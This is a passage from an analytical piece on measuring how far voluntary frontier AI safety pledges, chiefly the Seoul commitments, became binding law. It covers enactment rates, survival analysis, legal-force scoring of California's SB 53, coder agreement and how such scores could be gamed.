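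A count also gives every law the same weight. Of MultiState's 144 laws, 67 restricted deepfakes, 27 imposed no duties on anyone, and 22 imposed duties only on government. The other 28 placed specific duties on private developers or users of AI. Two of these, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, concerned frontier safety. If neither had passed, the total would have been 142, or 1.4% lower.

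Some of the measures in these counts limit or undo AI regulation. MultiState's definition includes "right to compute" laws like Montana's, which limits the government's power to restrict AI. Stanford's count of 58 federal AI regulations in 2025 includes the executive order in which President Trump told agencies to undo Biden's AI policies.

### The share of bills that become law

The enactment rate corrects for the number of attempts:

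enactment rate = bills in the set that became law ÷ all bills in the set

State legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025, by MultiState's count, and 144 (11.9%) became law. In 2024, 99 of 634 (15.6%) did. Neither rate is unusual, since on average fewer than 15% of state bills across all subjects become law, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*.

Passing any bill is harder in Congress. The political scientist Alan Wiseman says in UVA Batten School's *Scoring Effectiveness in Congress* that only 3% or 4% of public bills become law in some Congresses. If each of six federal frontier AI bills had an independent 4% chance of becoming law, the chance that all six would fail would be 0.96⁶, or 78%. The lack of a federal statute is therefore weak evidence that frontier AI is harder to legislate on than other subjects.

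The six state frontier bills that CSIS compared became law at a much higher rate than the average state bill. When CSIS ended its analysis in June 2026, governors had signed two of them, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, or 33%. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July, which raised the rate to 50%. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and the Michigan and Massachusetts bills are still pending. The final rate will be between 50% and 83%, depending on those two.

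The CSIS sample doesn't show that a new frontier bill has an even chance of passing, because CSIS chose bills that were worth comparing, and four of the six had already passed both houses of a legislature. MultiState (2025) looked for every AI safety bill of that year and found a dozen in nine states, two of which (17%) became law in 2025. The same article counted 320 deepfake bills, about 21% of which became law, and 33 broad consumer protection bills similar to Colorado's 2024 law, none of which became law.

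The cut-off date affects the enactment rate much more when the set of bills is small. By November 21, 2025, states had enacted 136 of 1,136 AI bills, according to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025). That is 12.0%, though the page gives 10%, and the rate had hardly changed by the end of the year. Of the twelve safety bills, one (8%) had been enacted by November 21. That rate doubled a month later, when Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act.

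Duplicate bills lower the enactment rate. In New York and several other states, legislators often introduce the same proposal in both chambers, so two bills can produce at most one law. MultiState counts a New York pair as two introductions and one enactment. If 100 of the 1,208 bills were duplicates, the rate without them would be 144 out of 1,108, or 13.0%. Researchers can avoid this by counting proposals instead of bill numbers, but they must then decide how similar two bills have to be to count as one proposal.

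Bills that carry over from one year to the next can raise the enactment rate. Of the 44 states that began the second year of a two-year session in 2026, 23 let unfinished bills continue and 21 made sponsors start again. In a hypothetical state, legislators introduce 100 AI bills in the first year and 40 in the second. In the second year they enact four of the new bills and six of the old ones. Dividing that year's ten laws by its 40 introductions gives 25%, although only 10% of the new bills passed. Following all 140 bills until the session ends is cleaner.

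A large number of bills can also be a sign of disagreement or deadlock, as with the rival bills in the Senate. From 2024 to 2025, the number of bills introduced rose by 91%, but the number of laws enacted rose by only 45%. In 2026, legislators in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). But by July 1, states had enacted 109 AI laws, down from 121 by the same date in 2025, and the number of states that had enacted any had fallen from 39 to 29. Brennen thinks federal pressure may have discouraged some states.

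### Credit for getting partway

A bill that died on the final vote lowers the enactment rate as much as one that nobody ever discussed. Wiseman and another political scientist, Craig Volden, developed a score that gives credit for each stage a bill passes. They designed it to compare members of Congress, but it can be adapted to bills.

The Center for Effective Lawmaking, which publishes the scores, uses five stages. In simplified notation:

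score = (N ÷ 5) × (introduced + committee + floor + passed + law)

N is the number of members in the chamber. Each term in the second bracket is a member's share of the chamber's bills that reached a given stage. A commemorative bill, such as one for a new coin, has a weight of 1, a substantive bill has a weight of 5, and a substantive bill that attracts significant attention has a weight of 10. Multiplying by N ÷ 5 makes the average score 1.

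Late stages are worth more because few bills reach them. Suppose a chamber has 10,000 bills of equal weight. The numbers in the table's second column are invented, and the last column shows the share of a new law's credit that a sponsor has earned by each stage.

| Stage reached | Bills that reach it | Share of full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 10,000 | 1% |
| Action in committee | 1,000 | 15% |
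| Action beyond committee | 800 | 32% |
| Passed the chamber | 600 | 55% |
| Became law | 300 | 100% |

Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill and the July FRONTIER Act both seem to be at the first stage. The Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Glossary* does not count referral to a committee as committee action, which requires something like a hearing, a markup or a vote. Press coverage mentions none of these for either bill. Both bills would probably count as significant and get a weight of 10. If every stage were worth the same, each bill would have 10 points out of 50, or 20%. Under the invented figures above, each gets about 1% of the credit for a law, which seems a fairer description of a bill waiting in committee a month before it lapses.

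This use of the score is only an adaptation. The Center for Effective Lawmaking doesn't publish scores for a Congress that is still sitting, because each member's score depends on what every other member achieves. The score also doesn't count work outside the formal stages. The SAFE AI Act scores zero because its sponsors have published a draft but not introduced it. The FRONTIER Act keeps its credit for the July text even though Trahan has since announced a revision.

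A sponsor's text can also become law as part of another legislator's bill. The center has credited sponsors for this since the 2021–2022 Congress. Counting this way would matter in Massachusetts, where senators put frontier AI rules into an economic development package. If the package passes with those rules, the original AI bill will still count as a failure under a method that tracks only bill numbers.

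Stage scores don't measure what a bill would do, as Democracy Journal's *Revitalizing Political Leadership* points out. If sponsors get a bill through committee by removing every difficult duty from it, its score still rises.

### How long a promise takes to become law

Time to enactment is the time from a chosen starting point to a law's signature. For a promise, the natural starting point is the day it was made. The first seven companies announced their White House commitments on July 21, 2023, and the Seoul commitments followed on May 21, 2024. California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

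| Starting point | Months to SB 53's signature | Months until it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 26.3 | 29.4 |
| Seoul commitments | 16.3 | 19.4 |

A wrong date can distort these figures. CSIS gives January 2027 as SB 53's start date, which would add a year to both numbers in the last column. IAPP's tracker gives the correct date, January 2026.

The better starting point depends on the duty. The promise to publish a safety framework comes from Seoul, so 16 months is the right figure for that part of SB 53. Companies had already promised the White House that they would report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations, so 26 months is the better figure for the reports the law requires on new models. Neither figure shows that the pledge caused the law.

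The measured time also depends on whether the count ends when a bill is signed or when its duties take effect. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 about 25 months after the Seoul summit, but its framework duty starts in January 2028, more than 43 months after the summit. Illinois's duty starts almost 18 months after signature, compared with three months in California, so comparing only signature dates would miss most of the difference in total time between the two states.

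### Why unfinished bills belong in the calculation

California, New York and Illinois took an average of about 20 months from the Seoul summit to enact their frontier laws. That average includes only states that have finished, so it isn't an estimate of how long a state needs. Michigan and Massachusetts, the other two states in the CSIS comparison, still have not enacted laws after more than 30 months. If both did so now, the average for all five would be about 24 months, and further delay would raise it.

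Statisticians call an unfinished case like this "censored". They know how long it has lasted so far but not how long it will last in the end. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they use a survival curve to deal with it. For legislation, the curve shows the share of bills that have not yet become law after a given time. The standard method, named after Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier, multiplies together one fraction for each time at which bills become law:

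share still waiting = product of (1 − bills enacted at that time ÷ bills still waiting just before it)

Suppose a researcher follows ten bills. Two become law at six months, so 80% are still pending. Three of the other eight were introduced only eight months ago, so they drop out of the calculation at that point, leaving five. One of those five becomes law at 12 months. The estimated share still pending is then 0.8 × (1 − 1/5), or 64%, so the estimated chance of enactment within a year is 36%.

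Simpler methods give worse answers. Dividing the three laws by all ten bills gives 30%, but this counts the recent bills as failures before they have had a full year. Leaving out the recent bills gives three out of seven, or 43%, but ignores the eight months they had already gone without passing.

Counting from the Seoul summit, the share of the five states in the CSIS comparison that had yet to act fell to 80% after 16 months, 60% after 19 and 40% after 25, so the median wait is about 25 months. Among all fifty states, the share has fallen only to 94%, so there is no median yet. The five-state figure covers only places where somebody had already written a serious bill, so the fifty-state figure is a better guide to how far the Seoul promise has spread. It is slightly unfair to Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota, though, because their legislatures hold a regular session only every other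 year.

Even the fifty-state figure depends on a judgment about which laws count as frontier laws. Brennen notes that Connecticut enacted whistleblower protection for frontier developers' employees in 2026, but none of the other main duties in the California and New York laws. If Connecticut's law counts, the curve falls to 92%.

Bills that die need different treatment from bills that are still pending. The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that bills leaving the calculation early have the same chance of passing later as those that remain. This is reasonable for a recent bill but false for one that a governor has vetoed. If the three bills that left the example after eight months had been vetoed, they would stay in the denominator as failures, and the chance of enactment within a year would be 30%.

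A commitment can still become law after a bill based on it is vetoed. If we count bills, SB 1047 is a permanent failure and SB 53 is a separate success. If we count states instead, California is a single case that was still pending after the 2024 veto and was resolved a year later, when its governor signed SB 53.

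## Measuring how much of a commitment reaches the law

California's SB 53 counts as a single success in a tally of laws, whatever it contains. To measure how much of the Seoul commitments reached the statute, a researcher has to split both texts into provisions and compare them one by one.

Counting the jurisdictions that address AI safety can give a very different result from counting the provisions that are binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and only the EU had a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. A blank in the data means that the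 researchers looked for a provision and found none.

### Three dimensions of legal force

Binding rules differ in how much force they have. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) divides legal force into three dimensions. The paper compares international agreements, but the dimensions work for domestic law too.

- Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds somebody.
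- Precision is how clearly the rule defines what they must do.
- Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts and agencies, have to interpret and apply the rule.

A rule can be strong on one dimension and weak on another. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but gives outside bodies almost no authority. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, is binding but vague, and courts have supplied the detail. Abbott and colleagues give obligation the most weight, then delegation, then precision. They treat a vague rule backed by a strong court as almost equal to a precise one.

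The table applies the three dimensions to some of the promises and duties on frontier AI.

| Promise or duty | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul: publish a safety framework | Low | Fairly high, with a named document and a deadline | Low |
| Seoul: do not deploy a model above the company's own risk thresholds | Low | Low, because the company sets the thresholds | Low |
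| EU AI Act: assess and mitigate systemic risks | High | Low in the Act, higher in the Code | High, to the AI Office and the courts |
| SB 53: publish a safety framework | High | High | High, to the Attorney General and the courts |
| SB 53: follow that framework | High | Whatever the company's own wording provides | High, to the Attorney General and the courts |

The last row differs from the Sherman Act because under SB 53 the company supplies the missing detail itself, and a court considers that detail only if the Attorney General sues. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

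Abbott and colleagues also list signs of weak obligation, such as conditions and escape clauses. The Seoul text in AGORA uses "as appropriate" four times and lets companies withhold information if publishing it would reveal too much commercially sensitive material. SB 53 keeps a version of that exception by letting companies redact trade secrets, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

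A rule's legal force is separate from how much it demands. For example, SB 53 requires developers to include their web address in every report on a new model. That duty is binding, precise and enforceable, but it doesn't make anyone safer. Abbott and colleagues warn that the three dimensions cannot be fully quantified, so any numerical score is a simplification.

### Two existing comparisons

The CSIS comparison of nine bills, codes and voluntary schemes lists the measures in each. All nine include a safety framework, publication of that framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Eight include security measures, the exception being a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. Seven include whistleblower protection, which is missing from the Seoul commitments and New York's RAISE Act.

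This is a good way to find measures that most governments and companies accept, but it shows little about their legal force. The Seoul commitments and SB 53 both count as having a safety framework, although only SB 53 can lead to a fine. The nine texts are also not independent. CSIS chose Anthropic's proposal over other companies' policies because Anthropic had written it to inform the debates over bills like these, so we should expect some overlap.

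Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* grades SB 53 on ten principles, using a four-level scale where 0 means absent, 1 means vague and 2 means partial. SB 53 does not reach the top level on any of the principles.

| Rating | Principles |
|---|---|
| 2, partial | Security, transparency, cooperation |
| 1, vague | Safety, accountability, governance, human-centered design, reliability |
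| 0, absent | Data stewardship, explainability |

If the top level is worth 3 points, SB 53 gets 11 out of 30, or 37%. Stanford does not add up the ratings. A good reason not to is that adding them up gives a move from absent to vague the same weight as a move from vague to partial.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of principles. SB 53 scores zero on data stewardship partly because it has no rules on intellectual property in training data, which its sponsors were not trying to regulate. Without the two principles on which it scores zero, the law would get 11 out of 24, or 46%. Even on transparency, SB 53's main purpose, it loses marks because nobody has to check that readers understand what companies publish.

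Stanford rates the law against an ideal, which helps in deciding what to add. It says the vetoed SB 1047 would have scored higher on safety, accountability and governance. But the ratings can't be used to measure how much of a particular pledge became binding, because the ideal includes many things that no company promised.

### Scoring the Seoul commitments against SB 53

A more direct method is to list the promises in a pledge and score how far the law makes each one binding. The example below illustrates this method and is not an established index.

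The hardest part is deciding what counts as one promise, and political scientists who study election campaigns have a useful rule. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) tracked more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries. The study's 2016 manuscript (Thomson and colleagues) defines a pledge as a commitment to one specific action or outcome that a researcher can later test, so "We support fair treatment for all" would not count.

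The main Seoul text yields about thirteen promises, though two of them barely pass that test. Each gets a score from 0 to 1:

- 1 if SB 53 requires essentially what the companies promised
- 0.5 if it requires only part of the promise, or lets the company decide most of the substance
- 0 if it imposes no such duty

| Seoul promise | What SB 53 requires of a large developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Write, publish and follow one | 1 |
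| Explain changes of approach in public | Publish material changes with a justification within 30 days | 1 |
| Assess risks throughout a model's life | Follow its own assessment process, with tests it chooses | 0.5 |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Describe thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but not what it would refuse to accept | 0.5 |
| Seek outside input on the thresholds and explain them with examples | Nothing | 0 |
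| Explain how safeguards, including security for model weights, will control the risks | Describe its safeguards and security, and follow the description | 1 |
| Set out what it will do if a model crosses a threshold | Describe how it reviews risks and safeguards before deployment | 0.5 |
| Do not develop or deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below the thresholds | Nothing, unless the company puts this in its framework | 0 |
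| Keep investing in its ability to manage risks | Nothing | 0 |
| Assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | Describe its internal governance and follow the description; nothing specific on resources | 0.5 |
| Report publicly on how it is carrying out the commitments | Summarize the steps it took for each new model | 1 |
| Share more detailed information with governments | Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | 0.5 |
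| Explain how outsiders are involved | Disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing risks, but not who checks compliance | 0.5 |

The scores add up to 7 out of 13, so on this scale SB 53 makes 54% of the pledge's content binding.

It does so only for the companies it covers. The full formula is

score = average over all promises of (how far the law binds the promise × share of signatories covered)

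The last four of the twenty Seoul signatories (Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI) joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025). It is unclear how many of the twenty SB 53 covers. Brookings estimates that the law covers five to eight companies and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. CSIS, using public estimates of training compute, finds that it covers only OpenAI and xAI. Brookings also writes that no current model meets the compute threshold, which contradicts CSIS and seems inconsistent with Brookings' own list.

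Brookings names five companies, and adding xAI makes six, or 30% of the signatories. Nearly all the relevant duties apply to the same large developers, so we can use 30% for every promise. The total is then 0.54 × 0.30, or about 16%.

### How easily the total moves

The table changes one choice at a time, except in the fourth row, which combines the two changes above it.

| Choice | Content that is binding | After adjusting for coverage |
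|---|---|---|
| Original scores, six of twenty companies covered | 54% | 16% |
| Score the promise not to deploy at 0.5 instead of 0 | 58% | 17% |
| Give that promise five times the weight of the others | 41% | 12% |
| Give it five times the weight and a score of 0.5 | 56% | 17% |
| Count partial duties as 0.25 instead of 0.5 | 42% | 13% |
| Leave out the promises on investment and on roles and resources, which are hard to test | 59% | 18% |
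| Add the eight "best practices" listed in the Seoul text | 40% | 12% |
| Assume that the law covers two signatories | 54% | 5% |
| Assume that it covers eight | 54% | 22% |
| Count only signatories with frontier models, and assume that it covers them all | 54% | 54% |

The score for the promise not to deploy is the most doubtful. A 0 seems right because SB 53 doesn't require companies to make this promise, but the state can penalize a company that writes it into its legal framework and then breaks it, which supports 0.5. With equal weights, the choice between 0 and 0.5 changes the content score by only four points. If the promise gets five times the weight, which is reasonable because it is the one most directly aimed at preventing a disaster, the difference is 15 points.

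The eight best practices lower the score because SB 53 omits five of them: red-teaming, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, marking AI-generated content, research on societal risks, and using AI to address the world's problems. It partly covers the other three, which are information sharing, security for model weights, and public reporting.

Coverage matters more than any of these choices. The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier models, so a signatory without one currently has little to comply with. Counting that company as a gap in SB 53 makes the law look weaker than it is. Researchers should report content and coverage separately and state which companies are in the denominator.

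The score also does not count what SB 53 adds to the pledge. The law protects whistleblowers and requires incident reports, neither of which the Seoul companies had promised. A separate list would show these additions better than a bonus in the total.

### Whether two people would give the same scores

One person's scores are hard to trust, so researchers usually have at least two people score the same material independently. The simplest check is the share of scores on which they agree. In the study of the White House commitments, two researchers initially agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague wording in the pledge.

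At that rate, two people would disagree on about three of the thirteen Seoul promises. If each disagreement were half a point and all three shifted the content score in the same direction, it could be as low as 42% or as high as 65%.

Identifying promises can be harder than judging whether they were kept. When nine researchers looked for pledges in the Canadian Conservatives' 2008 manifesto, pairs of them agreed 74% of the time on average. When seven researchers judged whether parties had kept 40 pledges, pairs agreed 93% of the time. The second task was easier partly because a country expert had already collected the evidence.

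Simple agreement can be misleading if most answers are the same. If a weak law contains only two of 20 promises, two careless coders who always write "absent" will agree perfectly. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), human reviewers found rule violations in five of 30 test runs of AI agents. A panel of three language models found only one of those five and raised two false alarms. The reviewers and the panel agreed on 24 of 30 runs, or 80%. Given how often each found violations, they would have agreed on 76.7% by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.767) ÷ (1 − 0.767), or 0.14. A panel that never found a violation would have agreed with the reviewers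 on 25 runs, one more than the real panel did.

Kappa can also understate agreement when most cases fall into one category. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports values of 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 for three coding decisions, notes this problem, and recommends reading kappa alongside the simple agreement rate. When scores are 0, 0.5 or 1, researchers can use weighted kappa, which treats a half-point disagreement as less serious than a full-point one.

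### Text similarity and language models

Comparing every state bill with every pledge takes a long time, so researchers may want software to do some of it. One simple method divides the number of different words that two passages share by the number of different words in both together. "The developer shall publish a safety framework" and "The developer shall not publish a safety framework" share seven of eight words, so their similarity is 87.5%, but they mean the opposite. The method also misses duties that legislators have rewritten in different words. Researchers can use it to find passages that a person should read, but not to score them.

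Language models handle paraphrases much better. *Wording Matters* (Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used them to find nine kinds of rules in 694 university documents on AI. The researchers first labeled 432 examples by hand. Three copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then searched the documents, a fourth checked their work, and a fifth settled disagreements. The first three copies disagreed on 31.6% of the excerpts. A researcher checked a sample of 342 final labels and found that 331 were correct.

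That is an impressive result, but the check has two weaknesses that would matter more for legislation. The researcher saw the model's label and its reasons before judging them, which makes it easier to agree. The sample also came only from excerpts that the models had found, so the check could not detect a rule that all three copies had overlooked. In a study of laws, a missed duty would be wrongly recorded as "absent". Somebody has to read a random sample of whole statutes, without seeing the model's answers, to catch such errors.

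Human coders are an imperfect standard too, because they disagree with one another. *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (2026) compared three human coders with GPT-4o, an older model, on the topics of parliamentary speeches. The model agreed with the coders about as well as they agreed among themselves. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.59 to 0.68 between the coders and 0.60 to 0.64 between the coders and the model.

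Errors may also follow a pattern. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026), which tested a question-answering system on AGORA's archive of AI laws, warns of invented answers and political bias. It advises against using such systems for policy analysis until they have passed enough quality checks. Random errors partly cancel out in an average, but a model that consistently scores one kind of law too high would distort comparisons between that kind and others.

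### Did the pledge cause the law?

Even a perfect content score would show only that a pledge and a law overlap. Legislators might have passed the same law if the companies had promised nothing.

Research on election pledges shows how easy it is to give a promise too much credit. In the 2016 manuscript, which used slightly fewer pledges than the published study, governing parties at least partly fulfilled 59% of their pledges. But in Germany, 45% of opposition parties' pledges also at least partly came true. Those parties held no executive power, so many of their promises probably came true because the government wanted the same thing. Governing parties fulfilled 89% of their pledges to keep things as they were. A company's promise to continue an existing practice is similar, so such promises may well reach the law more often than others.

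The same research gives base rates, but only for politicians' promises. According to Thomson and colleagues' summary of the published study, US presidents' parties at least partly fulfilled more than 60% of their pledges on average. That is a reasonable starting estimate for a president who promises an AI law, before considering who controls Congress. It doesn't apply to the Seoul commitments, because companies can't pass laws. It may also be too high for state politicians. *Do regional governments fulfill fewer election promises than national governments?* found that parties in Quebec fulfilled a smaller share of their pledges than Canada's federal parties, partly because the province shares money and powers with the federal government, as US states do.

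Several kinds of evidence can help to separate cause from coincidence.

The Seoul pledge came too late to be the origin of the idea of safety protocols, though it may have helped the idea spread. Anthropic had published its first framework in September 2023, and Senator Wiener's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, three months before the summit, already required a safety protocol. The timing of SB 53 points to the California report as an influence. Wiener amended the bill a month after the report came out, to include its findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

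Shared phrases are better evidence of borrowing if they are unusual. SB 53 and the Seoul text both refer to "unreleased model weights", but so did the White House commitments of 2023. The phrase suggests that the drafters drew on the same body of ideas, but it doesn't show which document they used. Much stronger evidence would be a distinctive mistake that appears in both texts, or an odd list that appears in both in the same order.

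**Drafting records.** In its findings for SB 53, reproduced by AGORA, the legislature wrote that major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". This is the best evidence that voluntary action mattered. It suggests that companies had shown the duty was practical, and that their uneven performance gave legislators a reason to make it compulsory. But the legislature never mentions Seoul in the findings, while it twice cites the governor's report or the group behind it. The legislature's analysis of the bill lists three advocacy groups as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project (California Legislature, 2025).

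**Comparison with cases without a pledge.** The ideal comparison, between similar states with and without a pledge, is impossible here because the Seoul companies made the same promises to everyone. It is more practical to compare provisions that were pledged with provisions that were not. On a rough count, SB 53 includes some version of six of the seven major measures in the Seoul text (a framework, its publication, risk assessment, mitigation, thresholds and security for model weights) and leaves out the promise not to deploy. Of five major measures in SB 1047 that the companies had not promised at Seoul, SB 53 kept whistleblower protection and incident reporting. It dropped the shutdown duty, customer checks by computing providers and the annual audit.

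Of the promised measures, 86% became law, compared with 40% of the others. Pledges may have helped measures become law, or companies may have promised only the measures they minded least and then lobbied against the rest. Twelve measures from one state are not enough to tell which explanation is right. A researcher could make some progress by asking experts who don't know which measures were promised to rate how costly each one is, then comparing promised and unpromised measures of similar cost.

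A company that signs a safety pledge may still oppose safety laws. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), Meta signed the Seoul commitments but opposed SB 1047, and later opposed New York's RAISE Act through industry groups.

### One path or many

CSIS argues that the pledges, state bills and EU Code evolved together between late 2023 and 2025, rather than each leading to the next, because many of the same people worked on them. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped write both the Code's transparency chapter and the California report. He is also one of the researchers who scored the White House commitments, so the overlap includes people who measure the results. State legislators coordinated with one another, and the same few companies and advocacy groups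 commented on most of the texts.

This account fits the evidence better than a single path from pledge to law. It explains how SB 1047 could include a safety protocol before the Seoul commitments, and why texts from different places use the same terms. If the same people shaped both the pledge and the law, the two would look alike even if neither had influenced the other.

The claim that "everything evolved together" is hard to disprove, and it does not explain why some measures became law and others didn't. Bengio strongly supported outside evaluation, which became a qualified duty in Europe but only a disclosure rule in California. Knowing who was involved can explain where proposals came from, but not which proposals had enough votes.

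A narrower version of the one-way account is also still plausible. The pledge probably made it easier to require safety frameworks by law, but there is little sign that it made it easier to legally require companies to keep their promise to hold back a dangerous model.

### How to game a score

If a translation score became influential, people would write pledges and laws to improve it. A company can raise the score by promising very little, since a law will easily cover a pledge with only one modest duty. Legislators can copy every heading of a pledge and leave the substance to the companies. If the scoring rule gives half credit for each copied heading, a statute could score 50% without requiring anything specific.

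Companies can also weaken a duty after it becomes law by writing vaguer frameworks. The content score for SB 53 measures only the statute, so it would stay at 54% however vague the frameworks became.

Researchers can distort a score too, sometimes without meaning to. Suppose a researcher splits the promise to publish a framework into four: write it, put it online, keep it up to date and cover severe risks. SB 53 would get full marks on all four, and its content score would rise from 54% to 62.5% without any change in the law. Fixing the list of promises before reading the law makes this kind of distortion harder, and publishing the whole scoring sheet helps readers spot it.

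Some companies also get points for commitments that don't apply to them. In the White House study, companies averaged 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images, but many earned those points because they made no models that produce either. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%. When a commitment doesn't apply to a company, scorers should mark it "not applicable" and leave it out of the average.

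### A small set of indicators

Six indicators together cover most of the route from promise to enforcement. The last column shows how each applies to the Seoul commitments and, where an indicator concerns a particular law, to SB 53.

| Stage | Indicator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Signatories that have published a framework ÷ all signatories | 12 of 20, or 60%, in December 2025 |
| Enactment | States with a frontier safety law ÷ all states | 3 of 50, or 6% |
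| Content | Average binding score, with the range under other reasonable choices | 54%, with a range of 40% to 59% |
| Hardest promise | Binding score for the promise that would cost companies most to keep | 0 for not deploying a dangerous model |
| Coverage | Signatories that the law covers ÷ all signatories | 10% to 40% |
| Enforcement | Penalties under the law, and the share of duties that somebody outside the company has checked | No known penalties; share checked unknown |

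The pledge indicator needs an accompanying measure of quality. CSIS cites a Midas Project tracker that graded leading developers on how well they kept the Seoul commitments. Anthropic received a B– and the others a C or worse. The "hardest promise" row prevents a law from looking strong just because it includes many easy duties.

None of the six evaluates whether AI has become safer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged it too early to assess in detail how the new laws affect companies' risk management or the harm that results.

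Multiplying the rows into one figure would hide the choices that legislators make. SB 53 makes 54% of the pledge's content binding on a few large developers, perhaps 30% of the signatories, which gives 16%. A law that made only 27% of the content binding on 60% of the signatories would get the same result. Which law is better depends on where the danger lies, which the combined figure doesn't measure.
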